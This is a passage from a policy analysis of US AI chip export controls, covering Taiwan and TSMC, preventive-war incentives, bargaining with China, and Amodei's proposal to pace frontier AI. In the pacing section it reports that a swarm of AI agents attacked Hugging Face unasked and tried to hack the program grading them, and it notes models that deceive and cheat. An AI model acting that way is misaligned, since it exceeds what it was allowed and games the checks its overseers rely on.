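An attack at the start of automated research would set America back only about four months. An attack two years earlier would set it back three and a half years, and would also delay automation, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Beijing would therefore gain little from destroying TSMC if it waited for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion. To cause the longer delay, it would have to attack while the explosion was still a forecast that many of its own experts rejected.

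China would not catch up quickly either. If America had 12 times as much compute as China and stopped adding more, China would need more than three and a half years to match it, even if its own stock doubled every year. China's growth might be slower than that, because many of its best chips are smuggled Nvidia products that TSMC makes.

A slower takeoff makes an attack on the factories more useful, because the chips TSMC has yet to make would matter more. But it also makes Δ smaller, which weakens the motive to attack. The danger may be greatest if Beijing becomes convinced, a few years in advance, that a rapid takeoff is coming.

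China could also blockade Taiwan. Stopping ships and aircraft from carrying chips out would have the same effect on American supplies while it lasted, and Beijing could end the blockade without having destroyed anything. Pham and Scholten expect other countries in the supply chain to retaliate against pressure short of invasion, though they think interdependence is better at deterring a full-scale attack.

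#### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in early 2025, including some for Nvidia, and has promised more than $100 billion for factories, packaging plants and a research centre there. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) says the United States is still unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. In January 2026 the Arizona chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery.

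New factories will take years to change this. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, up from $41 billion in 2025, but a factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected the investment to add almost nothing to output in 2026, a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, America will still depend on Taiwan then. If that happens in the 2030s, a Chinese attack on the island might no longer do much to stop it.

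Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see a danger in the transition to new factories. An attack on Taiwan would hurt American AI most before those factories are ready, which gives China a reason to attack before then.

Pham and Scholten worry that once America can make its own chips, it will have less to lose in a war over Taiwan and may be less willing to defend the island. They favour some production in Arizona, but not an attempt to move the whole supply chain to the United States. Moving chip production out of Taiwan gives China less reason to destroy TSMC, but may also make an invasion less risky for China.

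### Beijing's own reasons

The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and TSMC was founded only in 1987. For most of that time, chips had nothing to do with whether China attacked. China held back because its military was weak, the United States might intervene, and it hoped Taiwan would eventually accept peaceful unification.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will remain the main consideration, though they argue that the island's chip industry is becoming a target. The Chinese Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification, which Taiwanese voters increasingly reject. Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, close to the dates many forecasts give for automated AI research, though the order doesn't mean he has decided to go to war. The party holds its next congress in late 2027, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents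 in 2028.

China also has good reasons to wait. Its economy is weak, its armed forces have had corruption scandals and little recent combat experience, and its leaders may think the talk of AGI is exaggerated. AI is most likely to influence Xi's decision if he is already close to choosing war for other reasons.

Events in 2026 don't suggest that chip controls have brought Xi close to war over Taiwan. Trump and Xi met in May without settling their disputes over tariffs and technology, according to Pham and Scholten, but about ten Chinese companies got clearance to buy H200 chips. They were still on friendly terms in November, despite the new limits on rented compute. Beijing's restrictions on mineral exports harm China far less than a war would, and Beijing can lift them at any time.

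## What would the lead be used for?

If the controls work and no war follows, America will have better AI than China for a limited time. This lead is worth little unless America uses it to do something lasting. Supporters of the controls have proposed gaining military dominance, bargaining with China over AI safety, and slowing down to make AI safer.

### Decisive strategic advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way by every kind of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. This requires much more than a better army. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leading country would have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept.

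Suppose China could launch 600 warheads and American defences had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. Six would still get through on average. For a 90 percent chance that none did, the defences would have to stop each warhead about 99.98 percent of the time. Even if a first strike had destroyed nine tenths of the warheads, the defences would need to be about 99.8 percent reliable to have the same chance of stopping the remaining 60.

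Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what America would be leading in. One country can have the best model while the other has better robots and more factories, and someone still has to find the minerals for drones and build the drones. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's writing. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will stay an obedient weapon. He argues that an AI powerful enough to make factories and nuclear weapons irrelevant might not obey the government that owned it. Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop developing AI while China continues.

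The advantage would also have to last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that first-mover advantages in AI disappear within months because AI is software, which spreads. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, halving about every six months. Abiri, a law professor, is mainly arguing against the idea that governments must give up safety rules to win the race. If leads are this short, a country that drops its rules loses lasting protection in exchange for a brief gain.

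Chip controls were in force throughout those thirteen months and evidently did not preserve a lead in model quality. Supporters can reply that people were still doing most of the research, and that a country still needs chips to run a model it has copied.

### Rivals' fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but rivals may fear one anyway. They call the worst case "trampling", in which America uses its AI to threaten another country's survival. A private company's success can also cause this fear. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

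Fear of trampling could lead to preventive war, so Patell and Guest propose that America commit itself to restraint. It would promise not to threaten its rivals' survival even if it could, and would try to make the promise believable. A government can do this by making the promise costly to break, for example by staking its reputation on it in public. They identify two problems with such promises:

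- **Power shift.** A country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. An aggressive government could make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it had the advantage, and break it.
- **Type shift.** A sincere government can lose an election, or change its mind once it has the power to do as it likes.

America could avoid both problems by making trampling impossible or very difficult, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models' behaviour, and building hardware that prevents models from having certain abilities. Some of their ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet. They admit that it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain America would gain overwhelming power.

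But a rival probably won't be certain that America's lead would bring a decisive advantage. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that America would get it if so, and a 30 percent chance that America would then trample China's interests. The combined risk is 9 percent. If Beijing would tolerate a risk of 5 percent, America only has to lower Beijing's 30 percent estimate to about 17 percent. If Beijing were sure that the advantage was possible and that America would get it, America would have to lower that estimate to 5 percent.

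Chip controls make this harder because they raise the chance that America gets the advantage. A foreclosure guarantee, by contrast, would give up much of the lead's military value. America could still use the lead for bargaining or safety, so a government that wanted it only for those purposes would lose little by giving the guarantee.

### Bargaining from a lead

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper that engagement with China on AI safety works best when America is far ahead. IFP also wants tighter chip and tool controls, partly to give America more leverage. It says the two governments should use their AI talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways to verify that each side follows them.

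A lead gives China more reason to make a deal and America less. It can leave room for an agreement but rule out an equal one. As an invented example, suppose an agreement would be worth 10 in total, and each country could expect 3 from a close race without one. Both could then accept any split that gave each at least 3, including an even one. If a wide American lead meant that America could expect 6 without an agreement and China only 1, both would still gain from an agreement that gave America between 6 and 9, but America would no longer accept an even split.

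Beijing may refuse anything less than equality. The Communist Party's official history says that stronger foreign powers humiliated China for a century, partly because it had fallen behind in technology. During the Cold War, the first treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the two countries had already agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when America was far ahead.

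Critics such as Triolo, who objects in The Cairo Review to treating AI as a zero-sum contest, think the pursuit of dominance destroys the trust that an agreement needs. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and for tighter controls in the same essay, and China's commerce ministry responded with distrust, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei openly wanted to widen the American lead while admitting that slowing AI would eventually require cooperation with China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

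Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to cooperate anyway. After a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But by mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

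Like the guardrails agreed in November, the hotline was easy to agree to because neither country had to give up any AI capability. A serious safety agreement would require giving some up. The hotline also isn't evidence that a large lead helps, because American models were only months ahead at the time.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody had asked them to attack anything. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

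He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so there is more to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to work on alignment, which means making AI do what its developers intend.

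His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
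3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Export controls make the second step of this plan possible. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will overtake them. In the same essay, he therefore asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking tools, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres.

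In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again pairs "holding the line on export controls" with coordination with China. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

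A fixed wait matters most when progress is explosive. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, the generations took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A three-month wait would lengthen them to 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months. Because no generation could take less than the wait itself, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year however good the models become, while a 14-day wait allows about 26. Anthropic's own limit would do little to slow the kind of explosion Amodei fears. Even the longer wait would depend on a good definition of a new model, because a company could otherwise avoid the wait by improving its existing model in small steps.

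The waits also add up. If China had no such rule, five 90-day waits would use up about 15 months of an American lead.

### How long a slowdown could America afford?

With six times as much compute as China and λ at 0.5, America would be about 17 months ahead after a year of automated research. If America then stopped improving its models, China would catch up 17 months later, so America could stop completely for at most 17 months without falling behind. Any leaks would shorten this. If stolen weights and distillation saved China five months of work, America could stop for only 12 months. If everything American companies learned reached China within six months, America could stop for at most six.

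America could make its lead last longer by slowing its research instead of stopping it. The next table assumes that neither country's stock of chips grows and that nothing leaks.

| American research speed | Share of research chips in use | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | None | 17 months |
| A quarter of full speed | 1/16 | 45 months |
| 41 percent of full speed | 1/6 | Never |

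In the last row, America uses only as many chips for research as China does, so both progress at the same speed and China stays the same distance behind. This frees the other five sixths of America's research chips for safety work or customers.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar argument for Forethought. He thinks America has room to slow down because of its advantage in compute, which he puts at 9 to 1, not because its models are a few months ahead. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast, consistent with a λ of about 0.5.

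The extra chips would also let America use more AI than China even if its models were no better. If China put half of its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. With Rhodium Group's 6 to 1 ratio of American to Chinese compute, it would have 11 times as much. But Parrack warns that the lead is an illusion if China can steal or distil American models, and that AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined government. He would use some of the time gained to improve their security.

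Slowing down might use up less of the lead than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and more careful work might have avoided some of those delays. *America First*, a newsletter post, speculates that a slowdown in America would also slow foreign open models that rely on American ones. A Chinese company that only copied could catch up with a paused leader but not overtake it, though Chinese companies also do their own research.

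Amodei wants one or two extra years, and a 17-month lead would cover the first. If both countries' stocks of chips kept growing at recent rates, the lead would be about 10 months, which is less than even one year. By the earlier estimates based on Rhodium's projections, strict enforcement of the controls adds between two and six months to the lead. That would help with a slowdown of a year, but a complete stop would use up the whole lead and leave none of it for bargaining. Amodei told ChinaTalk that America might use six months of a two-year lead for safety. The same share of a 17-month lead, a quarter, is about four months. He also conceded that the whole approach "may be futile".

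Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a year or two is far too short, although the AI Futures Project, for which he writes, supports the controls. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the safety research. No plausible American lead is that long, so he concludes that America probably needs an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The amount of safety work needed is at least as uncertain as the length of the lead, and the controls can't change it.

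### Would companies with a lead slow down?

An AI company could just as well use a lead to make money. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In his own summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because a bank supervisor can back up criticism with the threat of serious government penalties.

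Some evidence points the other way. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to become common. Anthropic's six-week delay is a real sacrifice, although investors did not seem to mind, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. But the company's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic apparently will slow down much less on its own than it would if its rivals had to do the same.

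Anthropic, Amodei's company, has said that if one company paused alone, it "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. The new front-runner would probably also be American, so a longer lead over China would not help without a law or an agreement among the American companies.

The US government may not want a slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who responded to the plan with a series of posts about winning. A government that thinks this way would keep the controls and use the lead to go faster. The safety argument for the controls therefore also depends on a policy of using the lead to slow down, which Washington has not adopted.

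### The case for a joint pause

Short timelines can also be a reason to oppose chip controls. If superintelligence is close and nobody knows how to control it, the best response may be for America and China to pause together. Each government would fear that the other might continue, so they would need to build trust quickly and avoid hostile acts, especially in AI, such as chip controls. On this view, the controls make sense only to someone who is confident that superintelligence built in America would turn out well and much less confident about superintelligence built in China.

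The controls could also make a pause harder for America to accept. A pause would probably need the same ceiling for both countries, so America would have to wait while China caught up, and a larger lead would mean giving up more.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian governments would build powerful AI first. Other supporters of the controls would welcome a joint pause but think it unlikely, and doubt that selling chips to China would make it much more likely. Without an agreement, they would rather have the lead.

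The dispute depends on how much the controls reduce the chance of a joint pause, and on how bad the outcome would be without one. Suppose a pause is worth 1, an American lead without a pause is worth 0.5, and a closer race is worth 0.4. If the chance of a pause is 5 percent with the controls, keeping them is worth 0.525 on average, and lifting them is better only if that raises the chance above about 21 percent. Someone who expects any race to end badly might value the lead at 0.1 and the closer race at 0.05, which would lower that threshold to 10 percent.

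Lifland would have America pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. Restrictions on China would be a response to its refusing a slowdown, much as governments impose sanctions in response to an invasion.

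The controls already exist, so Washington can no longer follow that order exactly. It could lift them before any talks as a sign of good faith, but if the talks failed, it could not take back the chips sold in the meantime. It would risk less by offering to lift them in return for limits on AI that both sides could verify. Beijing would have to believe the offer, which might be hard because American chip policy has changed almost every year since 2022.

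## Which timelines and takeoff speeds favour tight controls?

Two people can agree about Chinese chip output, smuggling and American compute and still want opposite policies if one expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 and the other in 2040. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, compares the two views. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, China will be short of chips to run it, even if Chinese companies copy the models. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chip factories by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies money. The brief quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who expects the controls to help China come out ahead eventually, unless AI "does something in the short-term".

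RAND found a similar split in exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, although it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

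### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, tried to bring these assumptions into the open in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints the article in full. They ask three questions:

- Will AI accelerate toward superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", which means that it levels off for a while and stays much better at some tasks than others?
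- After one country makes a breakthrough, is it hard or easy for others to catch up?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls on the whole supply chain as far as Washington can enforce them |
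| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect compute, along with model weights and key staff |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Depends on why catching up is easy |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Nothing specific |
| Five | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Keep the controls, but don't let them hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| Six | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Nothing specific |
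| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Controls help less and could even backfire |
| Eight | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Nothing specific |

World One is the closest to the critical-window argument. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have a narrow window in that world when it alone had superintelligence, and would have to decide whether to stop others from getting it. They would consider a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project, or an agreement with China to limit development, though they expect the agreement to be fragile.

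In World Three, chip controls would be "essentially useless" if China had good chips of its own. If China kept up through distillation, theft or the spread of new methods, the controls would still gain some time. China in 2026 looks more like the second case, because its models are only months behind while Huawei's chip output is tiny compared with Nvidia's.

Sullivan and Feldman's advice on chips depends more on how hard it is to catch up than on whether AI reaches superintelligence. When China is racing and catching up is hard, they want controls both with superintelligence (World One) and without it (World Five). When catching up is easy, they are lukewarm about controls in either case. But the controls themselves help make catching up hard, as they acknowledge, so a government can't simply find out which world it is in and then choose its policy.

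The framework also counts superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2038 as the same world, although China might have plenty of its own chips by 2038. World One could turn into World Three if superintelligence arrived late enough.

Sullivan's case for tight controls does not depend on superintelligence arriving early. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) rejects the idea of a finish line, as Anthropic does. He describes loosening controls on advanced computing as voluntarily surrendering "one of the most decisive advantages" that America and its allies have, because compute speeds up progress in almost every other field. Like other supporters of the controls, he denies that they drove China to make its own chips. If he is right, tight controls make sense on long timelines too.

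### MacCarthy's conditional

In a Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy uses Sullivan and Feldman's article to defend the H200 sales that Sullivan had called "nuts". He accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and needed the best chips, which only America had, because a delay of a few years could then have given America a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is not imminent, he argues, looser controls are the right policy, because strict ones shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

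MacCarthy's claim that AI progress had stalled has not held up, but someone who still expects superintelligence to be decades away could use the rest of his argument against the controls. In Sullivan and Feldman's framework, however, the absence of superintelligence isn't enough to justify dropping the controls. They would keep them in World Five, which has no superintelligence. MacCarthy's conclusion requires World Seven, where there is no superintelligence and catching up is easy.

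Much of his evidence concerns catching up. He points to GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely on Chinese chips. He says it codes about as well as Anthropic's tools at a much lower price. He also cites analysts who think language models have become commodities. If that were true, withholding chips would gain America little, no matter when superintelligence arrived.

The commercial cost may be smaller than he suggests. ICLE cites a SemiAnalysis finding that American toolmakers soon sold elsewhere what they could no longer sell to China, and that their first two years under the controls were among their best ever. Nvidia would also lose little as long as companies elsewhere bought every chip it could make.

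alesziegler, a pseudonymous forum writer, turns MacCarthy's conditional around and would ease the controls if timelines are short, to build trust for a joint pause. The writer admits that the case for controls is stronger if superintelligence is a century away, but still rejects it. Countries mostly reserve such heavy trade restrictions for pariah states like Russia, and the fear of becoming a pariah discourages them from attacking their neighbours. America imposed one of these restrictions on China without treating it as a pariah in other ways, so Beijing now has less to lose by starting a war.

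This downside would exist on any timeline, but it is probably small. China still sells goods all over the world, and it stands to lose most of that trade if other countries treat it the way they treat Russia.

### Manheim's dilemma

David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued in 2025 that policy on chip production and exports comes too late if AI timelines are short, and that later events make it obsolete if they are long. New factories and power plants can change where chips are located over a decade, but they could do little before 2028, so an earlier AI takeoff would use the chips already in place.

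His long-timeline case assumed gradual change, with AI adding one to five percentage points to yearly economic growth by 2030. AI would then spread around the world long before faster growth gave any country a decisive advantage. Chips would tend to go wherever they were most profitable, because a trade ban works much like a large tax. Each country's gains would depend on how well it used AI, so a country that let its factories and clinics use it freely could gain more than one that merely owned the chips.

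One critic, who works on chip policy, objected that Manheim had skipped the years in between. China seemed unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so controls could matter for about a decade. The critic also argued that imperfect controls could still work. Sanctions on Russian oil are widely evaded, but they still forced Russia to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price. With ten times as much compute as China, the critic added, America could run ten times as many AI agents even if Chinese models were equally good.

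Erich Grunewald, who has researched chip exports, made two objections that changed Manheim's mind. The first was that Manheim had grouped together controls that take very different amounts of time to have an effect. Limits on finished chips affect Chinese models within about two years, while limits on chipmaking tools take about five.

Grunewald also objected to the idea that Chinese companies could rent whatever compute they needed. Big AI developers prefer to own their data centres or have exclusive use of them. Chinese privacy law makes it harder to use foreign ones, and the US government could cut off access at any time. The November 2026 rule on rentals shows that the risk of a cutoff was real.

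Manheim then accepted that export controls on chips would probably matter, though he was still not convinced that policies on where to make chips would. He still thought tool controls that first affect AI around 2030 would be no use if the decisive period was under way by then. He also thought that, if timelines were that short, the two countries would need to cooperate to keep AI under control, and fights over hardware would make that harder.

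### Six combinations of date and speed

The next table combines three starting dates for automated research with two takeoff speeds. The leader needs one year to reach some important level of capability in the fast takeoff and three years in the slow one, and the window closes when it reaches that level.

Under the timing condition, the window must close before substitution closes the compute gap. The table uses 2033 as the date for substitution. If tight controls caused all the extra Chinese chip production in Rhodium Group's strong case, the gap would have fallen to about 2 to 1 by then.

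The fourth column shows how many months tight controls would add to the American lead, calculated with the same growth law as before. The lower figure applies if the controls cause all of that extra production, and the higher one applies if they cause none.

| Research automated | Takeoff | Does the timing condition hold? | Months added to the lead | Value of each month | China's motive for preventive war |
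|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Fast | Yes, with 5 years to spare | 2 to 6 | High | Strong, but little time to act |
| 2027 | Slow | Yes, with 3 years to spare | 0 to 12 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 2030 | Fast | Yes, with 2 years to spare | −1 to 11 | High | Strongest |
| 2030 | Slow | Only just | −4 to 19 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 2033 | Fast | No | −4 to 16 | High | Strong only if America is still far ahead |
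| 2033 | Slow | No | −7 to 25 | Moderate | Weak |

A fast takeoff in 2027 is the only case in which tight controls lengthen the lead regardless of how they affect Chinese chip production. But the gain is small, because the leader reaches the important capability level before the compute gap has had much time to take effect.

If automation comes later, the case for tight controls depends almost entirely on whether they speed up substitution. If they don't, long timelines would favour tight controls, because the compute gap keeps widening and the controls add more to the lead the later automation comes. Long timelines count against tight controls only if the controls cause a good deal of substitution, which Huang believes and Sullivan and Amodei deny. The figures for the 2030s extend Rhodium's trends well past 2030, so their signs are more reliable than their sizes.

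Tight controls may not help even if the timing condition is met. A fast takeoff in 2030 would meet it with two years to spare, but tight controls could shorten the American lead by a month. America would still have much more compute than China by then, but its advantage would have been even bigger under looser controls.

The ratings for war come mainly from the simple model of preventive war. In the earlier example, American AI cut China's chance of winning from 50 percent to 20. With a one-year takeoff, that fall was far above the threshold for war. Over three years, it is ten percentage points a year, only slightly above the threshold of about eight. China's motive for war is strongest if a fast takeoff comes in 2030, because Beijing would have several years to see it coming and America would still get many of its best chips from Taiwan. By 2033, China might have enough compute of its own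 to limit the shift in power.

A fast takeoff therefore makes a lead more valuable and also gives China more reason to attack. In the earlier comparison of growth paths, the leader's software was about 60 times as good as the follower's after 18 months of explosive growth, but only about six times as good when growth was slowing. Supporters of controls hope for the larger gap, and Beijing would fear it. Clark argues that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, rivals may feel they have time to catch up, which makes preventive attacks less likely. Rodriguez, introducing an interview on AI and nuclear weapons, warns that a very fast takeoff could leave a country's adversaries too little time to adapt.

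Supporters of tight controls can't consistently assume a fast takeoff when they estimate the value of a lead over China and a slow one when they assess the danger of war. Critics have the reverse problem if they say a lead would be worth little but China would fight to prevent it. Those two claims are consistent only if Beijing overestimates what AI can do.

### A decision threshold

A simple calculation can weigh the gain against the costs. It needs four quantities:

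- *q*, the chance that the window falls before substitution.
- *B*, the gain from tight controls if it does.
- *S*, the cost of faster substitution if it does not.
- *W*, the cost of provoking China, which America bears either way.

On average, tight controls are worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*S* − *W*. They pay if this is above zero, which rearranges to

*q* > (*S* + *W*)/(*B* + *S*).

The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. With *B* at 10, *S* at 3 and *W* at 1, the threshold is 4/13, or about 0.31. Raising *W* to 4 raises the threshold to 7/13, or about 0.54. Someone who thinks the window has a 40 percent chance of falling before substitution should support tight controls in the first case and oppose them in the second.

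The dates in the table can give a rough value for *q*. Suppose that automated research has a 40 percent chance of starting in 2027, 30 percent in 2030 and 30 percent in 2033, and that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. The first two dates meet the timing condition at either speed, so *q* is 0.7, well above both thresholds. If substitution came in 2031 instead of 2033, a slow takeoff from 2030 would no longer meet the condition, and *q* would fall to 0.55, barely above the higher threshold. If 2027 and 2030 had only a 15 percent chance each, *q* would be 0.3 even with substitution in 2033, just too low to justify tight controls in either case.

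The threshold also depends on the other quantities. If Sullivan is right that the controls hardly affect substitution, *S* is close to zero and the threshold is only about 0.1 when *W* is 1. The lost chip sales that MacCarthy describes raise the threshold. America loses that revenue no matter when the window comes, so it adds to the cost in the same way as *W*. If the lost revenue were worth 2, the threshold would rise from 0.31 to 0.46. If *W* were as large as *B*, no forecast could justify tight controls.

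A fast takeoff raises both the gain, *B*, and the harm from provocation, *W*. If *B* doubled to 20, *W* could quadruple from 1 to about 4 before the threshold rose above its original 0.31. In this calculation, faster takeoffs therefore favour tight controls unless *W* grows much more quickly than *B*.

It might, because war is so destructive. Suppose the harm from a war over Taiwan would be 200 in these units. If the controls made war half a percentage point more likely, *W* would be 1; at two points, it would be 4. A difference of one and a half percentage points can therefore reverse the decision, and nobody can estimate the effect of the controls that precisely. Burdette and Demelash judge the overall risk of preventive war to be low, which is some reason to use a small *W*, but they don't estimate how much the controls add to that risk.

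### What Beijing believes

*B* depends on what AI can actually do, but much of *W* depends on what Chinese leaders believe it can do. They might overestimate or underestimate it. The next table shows the value of tight controls in each case, with *W* at 4 if Chinese leaders expect a great shift in power and at 1 if they don't.

| | Beijing expects no great shift | Beijing expects a great shift |
|---|---|---|
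| Window falls before substitution | +9 | +6 |
| It does not | −4 | −7 |

The controls work best if the critical window comes early and Beijing doesn't expect it. The worst outcome is that American talk of superintelligence frightens Beijing, and the technology then arrives too late for the controls to help.

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it is approaching. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. He also suggests that China might not want to stop America from getting there first, because it could steal the research and hope to use it more effectively. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In that case *W* would be small, but so would *B*,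 because copying would shorten America's lead.

According to the RAND study that Clark quotes, leaders who feared American AI would attack only if they also thought that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. They would also have to think that force could prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Chinese leaders could easily accept the first of these ideas and reject the others.

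A threat could defeat the purpose of the controls without a war. The theory of mutual sabotage, as IAPS restates it, includes the claim that America will back down rather than risk a world war. If America backed down, it would lose most of what it hoped to gain from its lead. With *W* unchanged, a 50% chance of America backing down would halve *B* from 10 to 5 and raise the threshold from 0.31 to 0.5.

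Washington can also try to reduce *W* without loosening the controls. Mueller describes three ways to deter an attack on AI projects: protect them, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival through measures such as transparency and shared technology. Protection doesn't depend on whether Beijing believes American promises, but America has to pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Reassurance may cost less, but sharing technology to reassure Beijing would reduce the lead that the controls were meant to create.

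### Which controls suit which dates?

Chip controls and tool controls provoke China as soon as Washington announces them, but they start to help at very different times. For a new control, *q* should therefore include only windows that are still open when the control starts to help.

New chip controls would mostly miss a fast takeoff in 2027, but they could still help during a slow takeoff from 2027 or either kind of takeoff from 2030. With the 40, 30 and 30 percent chances used above, their *q* is about 0.5, which is enough if *W* is 1 but not if it is 4. Limits on rented compute can work within months, so their *q* is nearly the full 0.7. Their advantage is greatest on the shortest timelines, when Chinese firms have no time to replace the compute they lose.

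New tool controls would first affect AI around 2031 or 2032. That is too late for the fast and slow takeoffs that start in 2027 and for a fast takeoff that starts in 2030. They would reach only the end of a slow takeoff that starts in 2030, which has a 15 percent chance. They would help with a window that opens in 2033 only if they also delayed substitution past the window's end, in which case their *q* would be about 0.45. Someone sure that automation will come by 2028 has little reason to support new tool controls for the sake of the critical window, since China would resent them now and the benefit would come after the window.

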